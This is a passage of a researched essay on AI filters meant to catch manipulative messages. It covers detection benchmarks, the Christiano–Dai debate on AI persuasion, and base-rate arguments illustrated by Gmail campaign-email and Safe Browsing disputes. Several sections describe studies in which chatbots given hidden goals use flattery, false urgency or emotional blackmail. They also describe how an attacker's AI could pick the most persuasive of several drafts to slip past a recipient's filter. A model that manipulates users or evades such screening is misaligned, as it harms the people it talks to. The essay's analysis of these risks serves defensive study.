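Manipulation is also rare in ordinary talk, so both teams searched for likely examples before labelling. As part of the MentalManip search, GPT-4 flagged 1,378 film dialogues, and the researchers judged only 464 of them manipulative. The searching raised the share of manipulative dialogues to about 70% in each dataset, presumably far higher than in the messages a user receives.

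### What the models score

Gao and colleagues asked several general-purpose models to answer yes or no to whether each dialogue was manipulative. They took the dialogues from MentalManip, ReaMent and LegalCon, a set of 1,038 courtroom exchanges. They also trained small models for the task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Film scripts (MentalManip) | Web videos (ReaMent) | Courtroom (LegalCon) |
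|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "manipulative" | 69.1 | 70.3 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 72.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.9 | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 63.0 |
| MiniCPM3-4B, trained for the task | 78.6 | 80.0 | 91.3 |

The score for always answering "manipulative" is the share of manipulative dialogues in each test set. None of the three general-purpose models beat that score by more than six points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell below it on web videos.

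The errors also changed direction from one dataset to another. GPT-5 Chat caught 94.5% of the manipulative web-video dialogues, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 85% of the harmless ones. In the courtroom dialogues, it flagged only about 5% of the harmless exchanges and missed more than half of the manipulative ones. Because a phone carries many kinds of conversation, a filter threshold tuned on one kind could be badly wrong for another.

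Training helps reduce false alarms. After training, Phi-3.5-Mini, a model small enough to run on a phone, wrongly flagged 46 of 199 harmless dialogues from the web videos, far fewer than GPT-5 Chat did. It missed 80 of 472 manipulative ones. Gao and colleagues still recommend using such systems only to support human decisions.

The results might be worse on real messages. MentalManip and ReaMent tested only on dialogues where all three annotators had agreed, which removes the hardest cases. The annotators would probably have disagreed about the sister's message, which would have excluded it from the test. On the other hand, the general-purpose models in the table are now about a year old or more, and newer ones may do better. But even a perfect model could not match all the annotators when they disagree, so some of the remaining error does not come from the software.

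Wang and colleagues noticed that models tend to mistake swearing and general rudeness for manipulation, which matters especially for the mother. In their tests, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of 899 harmless film dialogues as manipulative. The mood of a conversation is no better a guide, because joy and anger were the two most common emotions in both the manipulative and the harmless dialogues. A filter that confuses rudeness with manipulation would label the former spouse's insults manipulative when they are only cruel, and it could miss a suitor who is always charming.

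### When the manipulator is a chatbot

Much of the recent research asks whether a chatbot is manipulating its user, which is a different task from judging what one person writes to another. Results vary widely with the type of manipulation. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) found that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 scored between 65.2% and 89.7% at detecting harmful patterns in chatbot output, and were consistently weak at detecting patterns that undermine a user's autonomy.

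Newer models are not better at recognising every kind of manipulation. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports how well models detect hidden intentions in chatbot output. In one setting, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 88% of the harmless examples in the political manipulation category, while GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged only 6%. For commercial manipulation, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 31% and GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 53%. GPT-5.4 did fairly well on emotional manipulation, where it wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless examples and missed 14% of the manipulative ones.

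Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, measured how much chatbots manipulate. They gave 13 models a hidden goal in each of 1,000 invented situations, such as a nervous pensioner choosing an investment. Each model then talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played the user. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including flattery, false urgency and emotional blackmail.

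The judge had a large advantage over any protective filter, because it could read the private reasoning that each chatbot wrote before replying. It was told to count even a faint attempt to frighten the user if the chatbot had planned it. A protective filter cannot see a sender's aims this way, and even if the suitor has a chatbot write for him, the widower's filter will not see the chatbot's reasoning.

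Even with this advantage, the judge and human annotators agreed only loosely. Their total scores correlated at 0.459 after the researchers adjusted for some annotators scoring more harshly than others. A correlation of this size means that one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other, so Yue and colleagues seem generous in treating it as strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

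### Missing context

*What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed around the gap between what an observer sees and what is going on. It contains 29,480 clips from films and from Werewolf, a party game in which some players must hide their roles. The AI systems that label the clips have access to the full video and an independent record of the truth, such as the screenplay or the players' secret roles. They work out the facts, what the speaker knew, what an honest answer would have contained, and how the actual answer compares. The models being tested see only a clip of at most 12 seconds and must decide whether the speaker is, for example, withholding something, dodging a question or making something up.

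Bian and colleagues point out that the same words can count as different strategies depending on the facts and on what the speaker knows, and they accept that some clips do not contain enough information to identify the strategy. Strategies also vary with the setting. Speakers tell everything relevant in 59% of the film clips but in only about 10% of the game clips, and they are evasive in 4% of the film clips and 42% of the game clips. An observer who did not know that people were playing Werewolf would expect them to be far more honest than they are.

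*RCMN* (2026) reports a similar problem with misleading public posts. Given a claim and a little context, models could often infer how readers would interpret it, how strongly they would react emotionally, and what its author intended. They were much less reliable at identifying how the post misled people, particularly when the answer depended on something the author had left out or on evidence from elsewhere.

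This suggests that a filter could correctly detect that the sister's message is meant to make the woman feel guilty and will probably succeed. It would be much worse at determining whether their father really keeps asking for her.

A filter that reads only incoming messages has even less evidence. Suppose the mother has left four polite questions about the school holidays unanswered, and her former spouse then writes, "You are impossible." The filter cannot tell that she never replied, so the insult looks unprovoked. Reading both sides would fix this example, but people also talk on the phone and at the school gate, where they leave no text.

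### Christiano's case that a defender can keep up

Benchmark scores describe particular models at a particular time. In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, debated in online comments whether filters could ever keep up with skilled manipulators. They were discussing Christiano's story about a future in which AI is powerful but most people never encounter AI-written manipulation. Dai asked how people could avoid such manipulation without communicating only with trusted humans and machines.

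Christiano replied that automated systems would read most messages first and tell the recipient what effect each one was meant to have. A manipulator choosing a message has to predict that reading it will make the recipient do something for reasons the recipient would not endorse. A defender with an equally capable AI can make the same prediction and treat it as a reason for suspicion. Christiano concluded that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. He thought this was clearest when an attacker generates many messages and sends the one most likely to work, because the defender can run the same estimate on that message.

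Christiano did not expect filtering to provide most of the protection. He expected that people would mostly ignore strangers, and that many senders would have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. An attack would then cost the attacker something even if the defender recognised it late or only occasionally. He compared the problem to computer security and thought that civilisation might fail to cope with it, although it did not look especially hard in principle. Deposits would be a good defence against a scammer who courts forty widowers at once, but it is hard to imagine a woman paying one to contact her sister.

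The benchmark scores do not really test Christiano's claim, though they may look bad for it given how persuasive AI has become. They measure whether a model agrees with a few students about a word, whereas Christiano's defender has to predict what a message will do to a particular reader. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It studied how well changes of belief can be predicted, using 1,035 people who sought practical advice from chatbots, some of which had hidden incentives.

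Still, a filter needs to do more than predict a message's effect to recognise manipulation. Suppose it correctly tells the woman that her sister's message makes a visit 30 percentage points more likely. A fair reminder of a promise could have that effect, and so could a lie. The filter also has to know whether she would endorse the reasons that move her, a question Dai went on to ask.

### An honest conversation and an optimised one

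Dai imagined asking an AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name until he believes a certain ideology and spreads it to his friends, without setting off Christiano's filter. The AI would write what looks like a normal conversation about ethics. Dai asked how a filter could tell this from a real one, and what it would say to the user if it could.

Christiano answered that this depends on the attack. If a message contains a false claim, the filter can explain the error, and if it contains a threat, the filter can help the user stick to a policy on threats. Dai had a different attack in mind. The message could make a false philosophical claim that neither the user nor the user's AI could recognise as false. Checking the claim would require understanding which kinds of reasoning lead to true conclusions in philosophy. Dai calls this metaphilosophy, and nobody has a settled account of it.

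Christiano then set out a simple model. Applied to the friend who wants the man to convert, it has these parts:

- X is the judgement the man would reach about the religion after ideal deliberation.
- X′ is the judgement he actually reaches, after talking to people and reading what they send.
- X″ is his AI's best estimate of X once it has seen X′. The AI acts on X″.
- M is a message that the friend sends in order to distort X′, in the hope that X″ will follow.

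Suppose the judgement is a probability that the religion is true, and that X′ and X″ both start at 30%. The friend sends a moving story that would raise the man's confidence to 50% whether or not the religion is true. If the AI knows this, it can discount the 20-point rise and leave X″ at 30%. The man feels more confident, but his AI does not treat the change as evidence of what he would conclude on reflection.

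What if the message contains a good argument? Christiano's model assumes that the AI already knows everything the attacker knows, so the AI has already taken the argument into account. Two results follow:

1. The attacker cannot choose a message that will move X″ in a direction the attacker can predict. In the notation of probability, the expected value of X″ after any message equals the expected value of X given what both sides already know.
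2. If reading M shifts X′ in a direction the attacker can predict, the AI knows that X′ has become a less informative guide to X.

The mathematics is sound, but it rests on the very strong assumption that the defender matches the attacker's knowledge as well as the attacker's skill. The sister knows whether their father has been asking for the woman, but the filter has only the text. A more capable model would reason better from that text but would still lack the sister's knowledge.

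Christiano himself listed three complications. First, nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation. Second, an AI that defers to its user should do more than treat the user's judgement as a piece of evidence. Third, other people's behaviour is also evidence about X, and an attacker may know things about those people that the defender doesn't. He suspected that the third was the source of Dai's worry.

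### Seven messages from a friend

Christiano also described an attack that stays within natural conversation. The attacker thinks of several things a person might plausibly say and sends the one that influences the listener most. No single message looks odd, but their effects add up.

An invented example shows how a filter could catch this. Suppose the friend's AI drafts five plausible replies each time and sends the one that will move the man furthest towards conversion. Each draft has a score for how strongly it pushes him, on a scale where ordinary drafts average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the drafts are independent, the replies sent will average about 1.16.

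After *n* messages, the friend's total push averages 1.16*n*. For someone who sends ordinary drafts without selecting them, the total would average 0, with a standard deviation of √*n*. The friend's average is therefore 1.16√*n* standard deviations above the average for ordinary conversation. At seven messages this is about 3.1, and an unselective sender's total would be more than 3 standard deviations above 0 only about once in 740 attempts. Roughly a week of daily messages would therefore give good reason for suspicion.

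A patient attacker can do more damage before the filter detects the pattern. If the friend, who has been writing for months, picks the better of only two drafts, the average push falls to 0.56, and the pattern takes about 29 messages to stand out. By then the total push is about 16, compared with about 8 when the friend chooses from five drafts, so the gentler campaign moves the man about twice as far if pushes simply add up.

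The more serious problem is that an honest person can produce the same pattern. Suppose the friend writes only one reply each time and believes it, and that the evidence favours his religion. His arguments might then also average a push of 1.16. After seven messages, the filter would calculate the same total and have the same grounds for suspicion.

A capable defender can tell which of two messages pushes harder. But it never sees the drafts that the attacker rejected, so it cannot tell whether a run of messages is persuasive because the messages were selected to persuade or because the case is strong. Christiano recognised this difficulty and argued that it arises only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but the user and the AI do not, or when the user wants the conclusion to come from a process that includes other people.

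That exception covers much of ordinary life. People talk to their friends largely because their friends know things they don't, and many would not want to settle a question about religion or ethics without hearing from others.

Chatbots are easier to check in this respect than a human friend, because a researcher can give a chatbot the same prompt a hundred times, which is impossible with a person. Reading the replies it might have sent comes close to seeing the rejected drafts.

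### What filters could do to changes of mind

Before Christiano set out the model, Wei Dai guessed how such a filter might work. It might learn what Dai would naturally say and flag messages from him that fell far outside that range, on the theory that someone else's AI had manipulated him.

Suppose the man does convert, after months of honest thought, and wants to tell his brother why. His own AI might warn him that the message is out of character and will make his brother's filter more likely to block him, now or later, and then ask whether he still wants to send it. He may well decide to write about something uncontroversial instead.

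If everyone used filters like this, Dai argued, moral and philosophical progress would depend less on what people think than on what their filters predict they will think. The effect could also grow, because filters would learn from the messages people send, and people would stop sending the surprising ones. An honest change of mind would then look even stranger. For example, a filter trained on slave owners' usual letters would have flagged a letter from one who had decided that slavery was wrong.

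Dai also worried about people who ask an AI to protect their values from drift. They may be unable to tell drift from progress, since both look like a change in what a person cares about. A 25-year-old who tells a filter to preserve his values may be protecting a prejudice he would otherwise have lost by 40.

These errors might be very hard to correct. To improve the filters, people would have to discuss what counts as a legitimate change of mind, and they would hold that discussion through the filters. Anyone who argued for looser rules might be making an honest point or trying to weaken the defences, and their listeners could not tell which.

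Christiano replied that he had in mind a filter that looks at the effects of a message, rather than one that models the speaker and estimates whether the speaker is malicious. This is an improvement, because a surprising but harmless message would pass. The man could tell his brother about his conversion, and the brother's filter would check only whether the message was likely to mislead the brother.

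A filter that judges messages by their effects still has to separate those that mislead someone about ethics from those that teach them something. If its model of good deliberation were wrong about this, it would block the same messages as a filter that used a model of normal speakers. Christiano conceded that his proposal would look a lot like Dai's guess in the cases Dai had in mind, but he still thought a filter could identify what was wrong with the messages themselves without having to declare the speaker compromised.

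### Postponing the argument

Christiano's main reply was that people might not need to settle moral questions during the dangerous period. In this scenario, AI transforms the world within a short time, and people put off their hardest moral questions until afterwards. Until then, a user could tell an AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. The user could still talk to people about other things, so this would be much less drastic than living in a bubble.

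The reply is part of a broader idea that Christiano calls decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation means working out what we want, learning from one another and resolving disagreements, while competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Christiano fears that competition will speed up as AI systems join it, and that it will push people towards whatever beliefs help them win. If trustworthy AI systems handled the competition and kept their users safe, people could deliberate at their own pace, and the outcome would not depend on who was winning.

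Persuasion is hard to fit into this scheme because it belongs to both halves. In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob each need to hear the other's arguments and experience to think well, but each also has a motive to be selective, to mislead, and to play on the other's fears. Christiano credits much of this analysis to Dai and doubts that there is a clean solution.

He considers a few partial solutions. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately for a long time and then meet again, but they could not learn from each other while apart, and either might come back with hostile intentions. They could also agree not to manipulate each other, or not to race to become cleverer than each other. A whole society could adopt such agreements, preferably before people start to suspect one another.

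Christiano also sees a drawback to protecting deliberation too well. A community with bad habits of reasoning normally loses influence to communities with more accurate views. If AI systems shielded it from competition, it could keep making the same mistakes without losing resources. The same would apply to a group whose filters block every argument from outsiders.

Christiano was unsure whether people would stop arguing about ethics in the meantime. He worried that they would keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them from any manipulation that resulted. He was less worried about whether communities could learn to trust each other again afterwards. Postponement also does little for the man whose friend is writing to him now, because he has to decide whether to go to the service on Sunday. If his AI ignored the friend's arguments, that would itself favour his present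 beliefs.

Christiano's research group later found the same limit in a different proposal, for AI that screens out influences on a person's values that the person does not specifically want. The group accepted that this would not separate a friend's correct arguments from manipulation. Users could have preferences about which arguments to hear, but if they could not say whether a friend was being helpful or manipulative, the method would not resolve the question.

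### Barnes on filtering what one reads

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes is more hopeful about filters. She proposes machine-learning systems that distinguish manipulative material from useful information, which people could use to filter what they read. This is one of the two options she is most excited about, along with identifying AI systems that manipulate people and banning them or attaching disclaimers.

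Her argument depends on timing. Once persuasive AI is widespread, the people who control it could capture any attempt to certify what is truthful. But if people have already adopted filters that track the truth reasonably well, those filters can protect them. This is a reason to build and test filters early, while people can still judge them clearly. It also means that an early design mistake could last, as Dai feared.

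One tool she suggests would edit text and video to keep the ideas but remove the charisma and rhetoric. That could work well for a political speech, but less well for the sister's message, which is mostly reproach. An edited version such as "Father would like to see you" might be easier to read, but it would hide how angry the sister is, which the woman may need to know.

Barnes also describes how filtering could go wrong. People who fear manipulation would have more reason to make sure that they and their children see only material that fits their ideology. In her pessimistic scenario for ten years ahead, people may need protective filters to stay sane, and ideological groups become almost completely isolated from one another. In her optimistic scenario, most people also use a filter, a browser extension that removes advertising and any content that doesn't come from a certified human or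 an AI certified as truthful. The difference is largely that the optimistic filters select content by its source and that source's truthfulness rather than by the user's existing opinions.

Commercial pressure may favour the worse kind of filter. Barnes expects that assistants trained on user feedback will learn to give strong arguments for what the user already thinks and weak ones for the other side. A filter trained the same way would learn that the man is more content on days when it hides the friend's messages.

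She proposes narrowing what she calls the difficulty gap. Developers can train a model to persuade by asking people whether it persuaded them, but training it to explain things correctly is harder because experts have to check the explanations. For checkable claims about public policy, like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, better fact-checking could narrow the gap a good deal.

A commenter on her essay replied that the gap is probably widest in philosophy. Developers can easily ask people whether a philosophical argument convinced them, but no experts can certify that the argument is correct. A filter that learned about religion from such answers would rate the friend's messages by how convincing people found them, and an AI that picks the best of five drafts selects for the same thing.

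## Honest messages blocked by mistake

A filter could be far more accurate than any detector in the published tests, and most of the messages it blocks could still be honest. Manipulative messages are probably a small share of what people receive, so a filter that blocks even a small percentage of honest messages can block more of them than there are manipulative messages in total.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

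Suppose a woman receives 10,000 messages in a year, about 27 a day, and 50 of them are manipulative. Her filter blocks 95% of the manipulative messages and mistakenly blocks 2% of the honest ones. Over the year, it blocks about 47 manipulative messages and 199 honest ones. About 81% of its blocks are therefore mistakes, and she loses nearly four honest messages a week.

This filter handles about 9,800 of the 10,000 messages correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate. But a program that never blocked anything would be 99.5% accurate.

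The problem comes from the base rate, the share of all messages that are actually manipulative. In the table, the filter stays the same and only the base rate changes.

| Manipulative messages in 10,000 | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 91% |
| 50 | 47 | 199 | 81% |
| 500 | 475 | 190 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |

The last row resembles email, where spam makes up roughly half of all traffic, according to Google's reply to a complaint about Gmail (Google, 2022). An error rate that works well for spam can therefore be far too high for manipulation. The figure of 50 manipulative messages in 10,000 is invented, and the true rate would depend on how the filter defined manipulation.

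Existing detectors make far more mistakes than this imaginary one. Gao and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-Mini, a model small enough to run on a phone. If it did as well on the woman's messages as it did on the web-video dialogues, it would block about 2,300 honest messages and 42 manipulative ones.

The base rate also varies by sender. Suppose 1,000 of her messages come from strangers and contain 40 of the 50 manipulative ones. Among the strangers' messages, the imaginary filter makes 38 correct blocks and 19 mistaken ones, which many people would accept. Among the 9,000 messages from people she knows, it makes 9 or 10 correct blocks and about 180 mistaken ones. Nine-tenths of its mistakes would therefore block messages from friends, relatives and colleagues. This is a good reason for scam detectors to exempt saved contacts, despite the risk to the widower.

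### When a block is worth the risk

Some mistaken blocks may be acceptable if the manipulative messages do enough damage. Let *p* be the probability that a particular message is manipulative. Losing an honest message costs the user *L*, and reading a manipulative one costs *H*. Blocking the message has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, because it does harm only if the message is honest. Delivering it has an expected cost of *pH*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

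*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*

which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

If losing an honest message is as bad as reading a manipulative one, the filter should block a message only when it is more than 50% likely to be manipulative. If losing an honest message is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%.

In the example of 10,000 messages, 19% of the flagged messages are manipulative. Blocking all flagged messages would make sense only if an honest message did less than about a quarter as much good as a manipulative one does harm.

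By this test, the filter should block the suitor's request for 2,000. Suppose the widower would pay, so *H* is 2,000, and missing an honest plea from the suitor would be as bad for him as losing 500. The threshold is then 500/2,500, or 20%, well below the 85% the filter estimated from the text and the ten weeks of courtship. The widower may value the suitor's letters at much more than 500, but delivering the message would be the better choice only if he put the loss at more than about 11,300.

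A daughter who really is stranded may send almost the same words. If missing her message would harm the user as much as losing 10,000, the threshold for blocking it rises to 83%, well above the 40% that the filter estimated from the text alone.

The threshold for blocking the sister's message is high for a similar reason. If the message is manipulative, reading it may spoil the woman's evening. If it is honest and the filter hides it, she may miss her father's last weeks. Suppose the second harm is 20 times as bad as the first. The filter should then block the message only if the probability of manipulation is above 95%, which the wording alone cannot establish. A woman whose father hit her might weigh these harms the other way. If reading a manipulative message would hurt her four times as much as missing an honest one, the threshold falls to 20%. The filter cannot work out from the text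 how much each mistake would hurt her, so she would have to supply that information.

The formula also requires a true probability, which a detector's score may not be. About 70% of the dialogues in the datasets described earlier were manipulative, so a model trained on such data starts from odds of 2.3 to 1 in favour of manipulation. If it gives a message a score of 0.85, or odds of 5.7 to 1, the evidence in the message has multiplied the starting odds by only about 2.4. In the woman's mailbox, where the starting odds are 1 to 199, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 82, so a message scored at 0.85 would have about a 1.2% probability of being manipulative.

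With quarantine, the user can still find the message, but the threshold falls only if she retrieves a larger share of the honest messages than of the manipulative ones. If she would find 90% of her sister's honest messages in time and only half of the manipulative ones, the threshold drops from 95% to 80%. The widower, however, would probably retrieve the suitor's messages as eagerly as his daughter's.

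### Campaign email in 2020

The best-known study of how a large filter treats wanted mail is *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, which looks at US campaign email. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) created 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them all up for email from the two main presidential candidates and 234 Senate and House campaigns. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July and November 2020. Because every account had subscribed, a campaign email in the spam folder was a mistake at least in the sense that somebody had asked for it.

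The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched. In these accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook sent most emails from both parties to spam, including 95.8% of Democratic and 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo also sent a larger share of Democratic emails to spam, with a gap of 14.2 percentage points. The account holder's age, sex and apparent ethnicity made no difference.

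Iqbal and colleagues tested whether the gaps arose because the parties wrote different kinds of email. They paired Republican and Democratic emails that were alike in features such as length, capital letters and number of links, then did the same using the vocabulary of six groups of topics. The gaps shrank in some comparisons, but Gmail's stayed above 40 points.

The pairing could not cover everything a filter uses. In its reply to the complaint, Google said its filter considers the sender's domain, whether the sender has proved its identity, and how other users have treated the mail. Google also objected that the study had used 34 Gmail accounts when Gmail has more than 1.5 billion users. The small sample matters less than it seems, because the untouched accounts on each service gave very similar results. A better objection is that most people's accounts, unlike a new one, have contacts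 and a history.

Iqbal and colleagues had no reason to think that any of the companies had set out to influence voters. They suggested that the filters might have learned from people who marked certain campaigns' emails as spam, and then treated those campaigns' emails as spam for everyone else, including subscribers who wanted them.

Campaign email is also a hard case for a protective filter because so much of it is manipulative. Iqbal and colleagues cite earlier research that found false urgency, disguised sender names and subject lines that imitate an ongoing conversation in these emails. A filter for manipulation could correctly flag a lot of mail that people signed up for.

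### The dispute that followed

Three Republican committees took the study to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US campaign finance regulator, in April 2022. They argued that Google had in effect made an illegal contribution to Joe Biden and other Democrats by hiding Republican mail. The FEC voted 6–0 to dismiss the complaint (*MUR #7991*). Blumberg (2023), in *MUR 7991*, explained to the committees that Google had credibly shown that it ran the filter for commercial reasons and on a politically neutral basis. The decision settled a question of campaign finance law without determining how many wanted emails the filter had hidden.

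The Republican National Committee (RNC) also sued, alleging that Google had sent its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022. According to *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, the RNC said the diversions stopped once it filed the suit in October, although it was sending even more email before the election. The blog reports that the trial judge found this timing suspicious enough to make bad faith plausible at that early stage, but he dismissed the claims on other grounds.

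In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The judges treated filtering as a service that Google provides to its users, and the RNC was not a user. They also thought that giving Google a legal duty of care towards senders could deter useful spam filtering. The decision applies California law and is not a binding precedent. Still, its reasoning would leave the sister in a poor position if the woman's filter wrongly hid her message, because the sister is not the filter's user.

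In a 2025 letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, warned Google's parent company that it might be breaking the law if its filters kept people from receiving political messages they expected. He relied on press reports, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted that the letter did not announce an investigation. But his point about recipients is fair whatever Gmail was doing, since subscribers as well as senders lose something when mail disappears.

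Those press reports concerned WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform. A consulting firm had sent pairs of emails that differed only in the donation link. According to Townhall, a conservative news site, the version with a WinRed link went to spam with a warning, while the version with a link to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent, reached the inbox.

Krebs on Security (2025) offers an explanation based on where the emails were sent, not on their text. Anti-spam companies maintain spamtraps, email addresses that nobody uses to sign up for anything. Mail that arrives there suggests that the sender bought or harvested a list of addresses. Two of these companies said that WinRed's emails reached their spamtraps far more often than ActBlue's, and the head of one, SURBL, said that the company did not care about the political content. WinRed, a party to the dispute, counters that the blocklists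 Google relied on had labelled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering".

The test results and the spamtrap evidence can both be right. If a blocklist includes WinRed's domain because some campaigns bought addresses, a filter that uses the list will treat two otherwise identical emails differently when only one links to WinRed. It will also hide mail from a candidate who wrote only to people who had asked for it, because she used the same donation site as the campaigns that bought addresses.

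*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, who estimated the loss by comparing first-time donations through WinRed with their normal level. From 30 June to 15 September 2025, when Google stopped using one blocklist, these donations fell by 75% across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. In an earlier episode on Outlook alone, they fell by 83%. Ellis and Powell put the total loss at 142,126 first donations worth $117 million. That is about $820 per donation, which seems high for a first gift to an online appeal, so the dollar figure is more doubtful than the count.

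Even so, the losses to senders were probably large, while a subscriber who missed one appeal could expect another within days. The threshold formula includes only the user's losses, so it would have allowed Gmail to filter this mail quite aggressively. Adding the sender's loss to *L* would raise the threshold, and whether to include it is partly a moral question.

Republicans kept collecting evidence in 2026. In March, Townhall reported that a group called Inbox.GOP had reviewed more than 12,000 emails and said the results confirmed a bias. In August, Google announced a new programme for political senders, similar to one it had tried from September 2022 to January 2023. The new programme began on 8 September. Greenwood (2026) explains in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* that campaigns that pass identity and background checks can reach Gmail inboxes as long as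 users mark no more than 0.3% of their emails as spam over 14 days. Campaigns must also meet Google's usual technical rules for bulk senders (Spam Resource, 2026).

Democrats disagreed about the programme. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) quotes a Democratic strategist who called it a "VIP lane" and a gift to bad actors. Other Democrats hoped to benefit, because their party has generally been better at raising money online. A Republican strategist said that campaigns might now find out whether they had faced bias or just managed their email poorly.

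### Health pages behind school filters

Web filters were making the same kind of mistake long before the Gmail dispute. In 2002, while the US Supreme Court was considering whether libraries could be made to install filters, the Kaiser Family Foundation published a test of six popular programs. University of Michigan researchers set each program to three levels of strictness and searched for 24 health topics and for pornography. California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds* reports that the programs blocked 1.4% of health sites at the least restrictive setting and about 25% at the most restrictive.

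The programs blocked sexual health sites much more often. The Advocate's *Study* (2002) reports that they blocked nearly 9% of these sites at the lowest level and about half at the highest. Pages about HIV use many of the same words as the pages the filters were meant to stop. Similarly, a fair reproach uses many of the same words as a guilt trip.

According to KFF's own summary of *See No Evil* (2002), stricter filter settings blocked a substantial amount of health information but only minimally more pornography. The lowest setting already caught the obvious pornography, and the higher settings mostly blocked additional pages that merely resembled it.

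Even so, InternetNews' *Study* reports that only one school among 20 surveyed school districts and library systems used the least restrictive setting. This is plausibly because a school hears from angry parents when pornography gets through, but seldom from a pupil who could not find a page about contraception. The school chose its threshold based on its own *H* and left the *L* to the pupils. Modern software reads pages far better than these programs, which are more than two decades old, but it does not change this incentive.

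### Safe websites with a red warning

Google makes similar mistakes in public with Safe Browsing, a list of websites it suspects of fraud or malware. Chrome, Firefox and other browsers check the list and cover a listed site with a red warning page. A visitor can click through only by opening the details and finding a small link. Google says there is always a chance of misidentifying a safe site as risky.

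Site owners have described several such cases:

- In November 2022 the service blocked a small social media server that Brennan (2022), in *My experience being blocked by Google Safe Browsing*, ran mostly for himself and his friends. The server had been nearly dead until people leaving Twitter made it busy.
- In August 2025 customers of Files.com saw warnings on its sites. *Files incident* (2025) records that Google acknowledged a false positive the same day.
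- In September 2025 Google flagged the whole domain of a web hosting company for about six hours, as Selin, in *Google Safe Browsing Incident*, reports. The warnings also reached customers' sites.
- In December 2025 the owner of a new online shop, Bawou market (2025), in *False Positive*, complained that Chrome had called the shop deceptive immediately after it added a login page.
- In July 2026 a developer met the equivalent warning in Apple's Safari browser, moved to a new domain and met it again. The account is in the forum thread *Possible increase in false positive "Fraudulent Website Warning" detections in Safari (2026)*.

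The fullest account comes from Immich, a free photo storage program. In *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous*, Rasmussen (2025) explains that Google flagged test copies of the program, which the team creates whenever someone proposes a change. One flagged address was enough for Google to mark every site on the domain as dangerous. The team had to open a Google account to appeal. It explained that the sites were its own, and Google cleared the domain within a day or two. When the team created another test copy, Google flagged the domain again. Rasmussen's best guess was that Google's software found each new address on a public code site and classified the copy as an imitation of the original. The team planned to move the test copies to a separate domain.

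These accounts don't show how often Safe Browsing is wrong, because they all come from aggrieved owners and nobody counted the fraudulent sites it stopped. They are more useful for showing which honest sites get flagged by mistake. Matomo, which makes web analytics software, warns that false alarms are more likely for new sites and for sites on cheap hosting where unrelated sites share an address. A filter on personal messages may make the same mistake with a daughter who writes from a borrowed phone, because she, like a new site, has no record of good behaviour.

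### Mistakes that nobody reports

The Immich team was able to win its appeal because it knew that Google had flagged some of its addresses. Visitors complained, the team saw the warnings itself, and Google listed the addresses. If a protective filter blocks messages without notice, the sender gets none of these signals.

In the example of 10,000 messages, the filter delivers about 9,750, including 2 or 3 manipulative ones that it missed. The woman can report those, but not the 199 honest messages it blocked, because she does not know they exist. Her reports therefore include only 2 or 3 mistakes in a year, and every correction she sends is a reason for the filter to block more.

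Makers also overlook wrongly blocked honest messages when they advertise. Google said in its reply to the FEC complaint that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure measures only how much bad mail is stopped, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

Users can correct some of a spam filter's mistakes by moving messages to the inbox. Iqbal and colleagues did this every five days with all the campaign emails in the spam folder, using four accounts on each of three email services. After five rounds, the share of Republican emails that Gmail sent to spam had fallen from 67.6% to 5.3%, and the share of Democratic emails from 8.2% to zero. This counts against WinRed's claim that Gmail kept filtering campaign emails after staff had repeatedly moved them out of spam. On Outlook, the share fell by only about 5 percentage points for Democratic emails and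 8 for Republican ones. Reading every email in both folders made almost no difference on any of the three services.

Correcting the filter can work well, but only if the service learns from corrections and the user moves everything in the spam folder to the inbox every few days. Iqbal and colleagues note that people very rarely open their spam folders, so a quarantined message may be little more likely to be read than a blocked one.

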